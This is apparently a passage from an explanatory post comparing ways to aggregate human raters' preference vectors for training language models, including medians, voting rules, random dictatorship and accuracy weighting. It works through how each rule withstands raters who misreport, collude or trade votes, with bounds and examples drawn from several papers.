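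The post's main example is a song that briefly reached first place in Spotify's daily US chart in June 2026. A betting market paid out on that result. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth. People who had bet on the song could have made about 20 times their stake, but Castle notes there is no public proof that any of them were behind the streams.

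Fake accounts of this kind raise f, and a developer can't detect that a thousand accounts belong to one person by choosing a different aggregation rule. The Arena's developers have been adding login requirements and tests that distinguish people from bots. The geometric median gives each account an equal pull, so a developer who collects preference vectors from the public would need similar checks to ensure that each person gets only one.

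## Would another way of combining preferences leave less to gain?

Some rules leave a rater nothing to gain by lying, whatever the other raters report. The simplest is the coordinate-wise median, which does this even when raters are few or their reports aren't independent. But its result depends on the developer's choice of axes, and most of the other rules ignore how strongly raters feel.

### A separate median on each axis

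On a single axis, a rater brings the ordinary median as close to their target as they can by reporting honestly. The coordinate-wise median takes the median on each axis separately, so an honest report minimizes the gap on every axis. Squared straight-line distance is the sum of the squares of these gaps, so an honest report also minimizes the distance to the target, and the strategic gain is exactly 1. With an even number of raters, the developer can keep this property by always taking the lower of the two middle values.

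The same argument applies to raters who care more about some axes than others. Stretching the axes can't make the geometric median strategyproof for two raters with different priorities, but the coordinate-wise median is strategyproof for both as long as each rater judges the axes separately.

It can fail when a rater cares about a combination of axes. Suppose a rater wants zero weight on both detail and caution, but mainly wants the two weights to add up to zero. If the other reports keep the weight on detail at 1 or above, an honest report gives (1, 0), while pretending to dislike caution can give (1, −1), which adds up to zero.

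A rater with no incentive to lie can still have a large influence on the result. In the four-camp crowd with X = 10, half of the 10,000 raters want a weight of −10 on detail and half want 10. One more rater can set the coordinate-wise median anywhere between those values, and has no reason to lie because an honest report gets them exactly the weight they want. The same rater can move the geometric median by only about 0.10. If one camp had two more members than the other, the coordinate-wise median would jump to the larger camp's weight and the extra rater couldn't move it, while the geometric median would stay near the centre.

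### What the coordinate-wise median costs

A developer who wants exact strategyproofness has few alternatives. Under Jia's four conditions, described earlier, a strategyproof rule must use a fixed set of perpendicular axes and pick the report at a fixed rank on each one. The fourth condition, bounded influence, forbids picking the highest or lowest report on any axis, but all other rules of this kind are strategyproof.

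Jia also compares these rules by the total distance from the result to all the reports, which the geometric median minimises. For three or more raters in any number of dimensions, the coordinate-wise median has the smallest worst-case ratio to that minimum among strategyproof rules that treat raters alike. Gravin and Jia had shown in 2025 that its ratio is never more than

√(6√3 − 8) ≈ 1.55,

and that some examples come arbitrarily close to this as the number of dimensions grows. In the worst case, then, exact strategyproofness raises the total distance by about 55 per cent.

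Treating raters unequally can help in small groups. With four raters in three or more dimensions, counting one rater's report twice gives a worst-case ratio of √2, or about 1.41, while the ordinary coordinate-wise median has a ratio of at least 1.49. Jia proved that this advantage disappears as the number of raters grows.

The coordinate-wise median can have a more serious problem that is hard to see from total distance. Suppose three raters have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so each cares about only one feature. On every axis two of the three weights are zero, so the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), and the reward model gives every answer the same score. No weighted average of the raters' vectors gives this result. The geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which all three raters prefer to (0, 0, 0). The coordinate-wise median can also be zero with thousands of features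 if each rater cares about only a few of them.

The developer also has to choose the axes. In the first example, rotating them by 45 degrees changed the combined weight on caution from 1 to 4. Learned features do not determine the axes, because rotating the features and every rater's weights together leaves all the rewards unchanged. If raters care about the model's behaviour, the developer can stretch the space so that distances reflect behaviour, but this still leaves a choice, because any perpendicular axes in the stretched space would give a strategyproof rule. The developer must fix the axes before seeing the reports. If the axes followed the directions in which raters disagree most, for example, a rater could gain by submitting a report that shifts the axes.

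Under the coordinate-wise median, a group whose members share a single target gains nothing by lying, however large it is, because honest reports already bring the median on each axis as close to that target as the group can get it. Members with different targets can gain by agreeing to report a compromise. In the three-rater example, if the first two both report (0.5, 0.5, 0), that becomes the median. Each is then 0.71 from their target instead of 1, and the third is worse off.

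If each weight is set to the median of the raters' reported values, a group with less than half of the reports can't push any weight outside the range of the other raters' weights. A group with 10 per cent of the reports can move each weight at most to the others' 44th or 56th percentile. If the others' weights are normally distributed with equal spread on many axes, a group that moves every weight this far shifts the result by about 0.14 times the typical distance between the others' vectors and their centre. The same group could shift the geometric median by 0.11 times that distance.

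### When raters want rewards

A rater who wants as much detail as possible, rather than a particular weight on it, can also gain by exaggerating under the coordinate-wise median, because reporting a weight of 100 instead of 1 may raise the middle value. Kleine Buening and colleagues study raters of this kind, who judge a trained model by the reward it earns under their own preference vector.

One dishonest rater can ruin a method that maximises the average estimated reward. In a version of the paper's example with eleven raters, ten have the vector (0.1, 0, 0), the eleventh has (0, 1, 0), and the model must choose between two answers.

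| Answer | Features | Total score if all are honest | Total score if the eleventh rater reports (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0.99990, 0, 0) | 0.99990 | 0.99990 |
| Second | (0, 0.01, 0.99995) | 0.01 | 0.99995 |

The lie makes the second answer win. The eleventh rater's reward rises from zero to 0.01, and each of the others drops from about 0.1 to zero, so the group loses 99 per cent of its total reward. Capping the length of reports would not have prevented this, because the rater's false vector is no longer than their true one. Either kind of median would have prevented it, because ten of the eleven reports are identical.

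Protecting the worst-off rater doesn't prevent lying either. In another of their examples, two raters have vectors (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), and the two possible answers have features (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0). MaxMin-RLHF maximises the lowest reward, so it picks the first answer, which gives both raters 0.5. If the first rater reports (1, −1), their reward from that answer appears to be 0, so MaxMin-RLHF switches to the second answer and their actual reward rises to 0.75.

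A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total reward. The proof gives every answer its own feature, so that raters' vectors can express any ranking of the answers. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, no such rule can choose among three or more options unless one voter always decides. If the rule may use chance, it must be a lottery over rules in each of which either one voter decides or only two fixed options can ever win.

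To see where the factor of k comes from, suppose ten raters each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else. They all value the same second choice at 0.99. Letting any one rater decide gives a total reward of about 1, while the shared second choice would give 9.9. A group with less conflict, or with a shared favourite, would lose much less reward by letting one rater decide.

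### A median that allows for estimation error

To avoid this worst case, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the average features a model can produce form a box, which they call a hyperrectangle. The developer can then raise or lower the model's average level of detail without affecting its caution or any other feature. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has five steps:

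1. Fit a vector to each rater's comparisons.
2. Around each fitted vector, draw the set of vectors that are also plausible given those comparisons.
3. Take one plausible vector per rater in every possible combination, and compute the coordinate-wise median of each combination.
4. Score each possible model by its lowest reward under any of these medians.
5. Choose the model with the highest score.

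With unlimited labels, each rater has only one plausible vector. Because the developer can set each feature separately, the best model has each feature at its maximum if the median weight on it is positive and at its minimum if the median is negative. The size of the weight no longer matters, so the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature, and no rater can gain by voting against their own preference.

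With limited labels, a rater can gain by exaggerating. Suppose a feature can range from −1 to 1, and the plausible medians for it run from −0.2 to 0.3 regardless of the other features. The cautious choice is to set the feature to zero, because any other value could produce a negative reward. A rater who mildly favours the feature can answer more decisively, which may push the whole range of medians above zero. The cautious choice would then be to set the feature to 1.

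Kleine Buening and colleagues bound what any lie can add to a rater's expected reward. If d is the number of features and n the number of labels per rater, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

added reward ≤ constant · κ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n).

The coverage number κ is large when the rater's comparisons contain little information about features that a trained model could vary. κ has to account for every possible model, not just the best one, because a lie could lead training to produce any of them. Quadrupling the number of labels roughly halves the bound.

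At realistic sample sizes, the bound may be larger than any possible gain. For example, assume five features, 25 labels per rater and rewards between −1 and 1. If the answers in each comparison differ by only 0.1 in caution, but a trained model could move its average caution to 1, then κ is at least 10. The constant includes a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward, and here that factor is about 5. Even without the logarithm and the remaining constants, the bound is about 23, although no lie could add more than 2.

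This result holds whatever the other raters report, even if they are few, correlated or colluding. The geometric median's theorem requires many independent reports and takes each rater's preference vector as given. It also limits a ratio of distances, whereas this result limits a difference in reward.

The box assumption is demanding. If a model can only choose between a detailed answer with features (1, 0) and a cautious one with (0, 1), more detail always means less caution, and the possible averages lie on a line. A rater with the vector (1, 0.8) wants the detailed answer. If the other raters' middle weights on detail and caution are both near 0.5, an honest report pulls both upwards. Reporting (1, 0) instead raises the weight on detail and lowers the weight on caution, which may be enough to change the model's answer.

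### Does the median reach the best model?

Kleine Buening and colleagues also bound the average reward that their method gives up compared with the best model when raters are honest:

loss ≤ constant · √(d log(k/δ) / k) + constant · k · κ* · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n).

κ* measures how well the raters' comparisons cover the best model alone. The first term is the loss from using a median instead of the mean. The second comes from errors in the fitted vectors, and it grows with the number of raters unless each rater also labels many more comparisons. With 100 raters and five features, k√(d/n) falls to 0.1 only when each rater has labeled 5 million comparisons. The same bound holds if each rater follows any strategy that is at least as good for them as every alternative, whatever the other raters do.

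The first term relies on the lemma, false in general, that the coordinate-wise median of many independent raters' preference vectors approaches their mean. This is true for symmetric distributions but not for skewed ones. Suppose 70 per cent of raters put a weight of −0.01 on some feature and 30 per cent put a weight of 1 on it. As more raters are added, the mean approaches 0.293 and the median approaches −0.01.

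If the feature can range from −1 to 1, the method sets it to −1 because a majority very slightly dislikes it. The average reward is then −0.293, when it could have been 0.293. More raters and labels would not close this gap. The claim that the method converges to the best model therefore needs a further condition, such as a symmetric distribution of raters' weights on each feature.

### Voting on each question

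The developer can avoid choosing axes by letting raters vote on answers. In the two-answer setting that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, a rater's vector determines which answer they prefer, and that preference counts as their vote. The developer may combine the votes by majority or by any other rule under which an extra vote for an answer never makes it less likely to win and a unanimous choice always wins.

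All such rules are strategyproof for raters who want the highest total reward. Their total is a sum over questions, and on each question an honest vote does at least as well as a dishonest one. A rater's honest vector gives the correct vote on every question, and exaggerating it changes none of those votes. If the developer actually settles each question by a vote, the rules are strategyproof even for a rater who cares about only one question, such as what the model says about their employer.

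The result is compatible with the 1/k limit because each question has only two answers. A language model can usually give many answers to a prompt, and majority voting on pairs loses its guarantee in that case.

Random dictatorship does extend to this setting. The developer gives each rater a fixed chance of being picked, and must set these chances before seeing any reports. The developer then answers each question as the picked rater would want. A rater's report matters only when they are picked, so raters do best by reporting honestly. Pooled training approaches this rule when raters always choose the answer they prefer.

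Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that a single vector of weights can usually replace a lottery held for each user query and give every rater the same expected total reward. In the remaining cases, it can come as close to that reward as desired. Individual answers may still differ from those of the lottery, so a rater who cares about one question no longer has the same protection.

Both voting rules ignore how strongly raters feel. Suppose nine of ten raters prefer one answer by 0.1 each and the tenth prefers the other by 1. The second answer has the higher total reward, but a majority vote never picks it and a random dictatorship picks it only 10 per cent of the time. Tossing a coin would give the group a higher total reward on average than either rule. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that in cases like this a random dictatorship can lose nearly all of the achievable reward, or more.

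They also used vectors fitted to real choices to measure the loss relative to a model that maximises the raters' total reward. The majority margin in the table is the average gap between the shares of raters on the two sides of a question.

| Dataset | Majority margin | Reward lost by random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Language model responses | 0.60 | 26.0% |
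| Food donation | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Self-driving car dilemmas | 0.41 | 41.8% |

A simple calculation explains the trend. If all raters felt equally strongly and split 70 to 30 on a question, the margin would be 0.4. A random dictatorship would achieve 40 per cent of the best possible improvement in reward over a coin toss, because it would give the less popular answer 30 per cent of the time. The measured losses are smaller than this suggests, presumably because raters tend to agree more on the questions they care most about. Majority voting would lose nothing if all raters felt equally strongly, but Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test it on these data.

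When choices were nearly deterministic, the random dictatorship spread rewards more evenly than pooled training or the reward-maximising model. But in the data on language model responses, which came from 2,387 people, it left some of them worse off than a model that chose at random.

Under either voting rule, a group whose members all have the same preferences gains nothing by lying. But raters with different priorities can trade votes. Suppose two raters disagree on two questions, and each cares ten times as much about one question as the other, but not the same one. If both report the sum of their vectors, each concedes the question they care less about, and both can gain. In a random dictatorship, a group with a 10 per cent chance of being picked decides only 10 per cent of the answers, even if its members trade votes.

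### Giving more weight to accurate raters

Sometimes the developer later finds out which answer was right. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) uses that answer to reward honest reports. In one example, drivers tell a navigation service how likely it is that a road is congested, and road sensors later show whether it was.

In each round the platform takes a weighted average of the reported probabilities. Once it knows the truth, coded as 0 or 1, it updates each rater's weight:

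new weight = old weight · (1 − a · average squared error).

The step size a controls how fast inaccurate raters lose weight. With squared error, raters do best by reporting what they believe. For example, a rater who thinks congestion is 70 per cent likely expects an error of 0.21 if they report 0.7, and 0.30 if they report 1. Hao and Duan show that a common alternative, which shrinks weights exponentially with the error, can reward exaggeration.

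They measure performance by regret, the platform's total squared error minus that of the most accurate single rater. With N raters and T rounds, their scheme's regret is at most

3√(T ln N / 2).

For 50 raters, the average per round is at most 0.19 after 500 rounds and 0.04 after 10,000, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the verified answers are wrong with probability at most ε, a rater's best report differs from their true belief by at most ε.

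A median of the reported probabilities is also strategyproof on each question, but Hao and Duan prove that its average regret need not vanish, because it doesn't give more weight to raters who have been accurate. In one of their simulations, the best of five raters was within 0.1 of the truth and the middle one was off by about 0.6. The median's squared error therefore stays at about 0.36 however long the platform runs. Under the weighting scheme, the best rater's share of the total weight rose above 90 per cent within 500 rounds.

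This comparison requires a true answer. Sensors can show whether a road is congested, but no later measurement can show how cautious a medical answer should be. On questions like this, the scheme would favour whichever raters agreed with the developer's chosen standard.

The guarantee also covers only raters who want a large weight, perhaps because the platform pays by weight. A rater who wants to steer the model could report honestly until they had 90 per cent of the weight, and then start lying. With the step size for five raters and 500 rounds, their share would take at least 40 rounds to fall to half, even if they gave the worst possible reports.

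### The rules compared

In this table, "known vectors" means that the developer knows each reported vector exactly, without errors from fitting it to labels.

| Rule | What one rater can gain by lying | Main assumptions | Dependence on axes | Groups | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | A factor of about 1 + α at most, in a large crowd | Independent reports from a smooth distribution; known vectors; raters care about distance | On their scale, not their direction | Same limit for a small group with one target | None in total distance |
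| Coordinate-wise median | Nothing | Known vectors; raters judge each axis separately | On their direction, not their scale | Members with different targets can gain by agreeing on a compromise | Total distance up to 1.55 times the minimum |
| Pessimistic Median of MLEs | Extra reward that shrinks as labels per rater increase | The model can set each feature separately; comparisons cover all features | On their direction | No proved limit | Can override strong minority preferences |
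| Majority vote on each question | Nothing | Two answers per question; known vectors | None | Members can gain by trading votes | Can override strong minority preferences |
| Random dictatorship | Nothing | Chances fixed in advance; known vectors | None | Members can gain by trading votes | 16 to 42 per cent of the best reward in four datasets |
| Accuracy weighting | Nothing, if raters only want weight | The platform later learns the true answer | Does not apply | No proved limit | Small average regret after many rounds |
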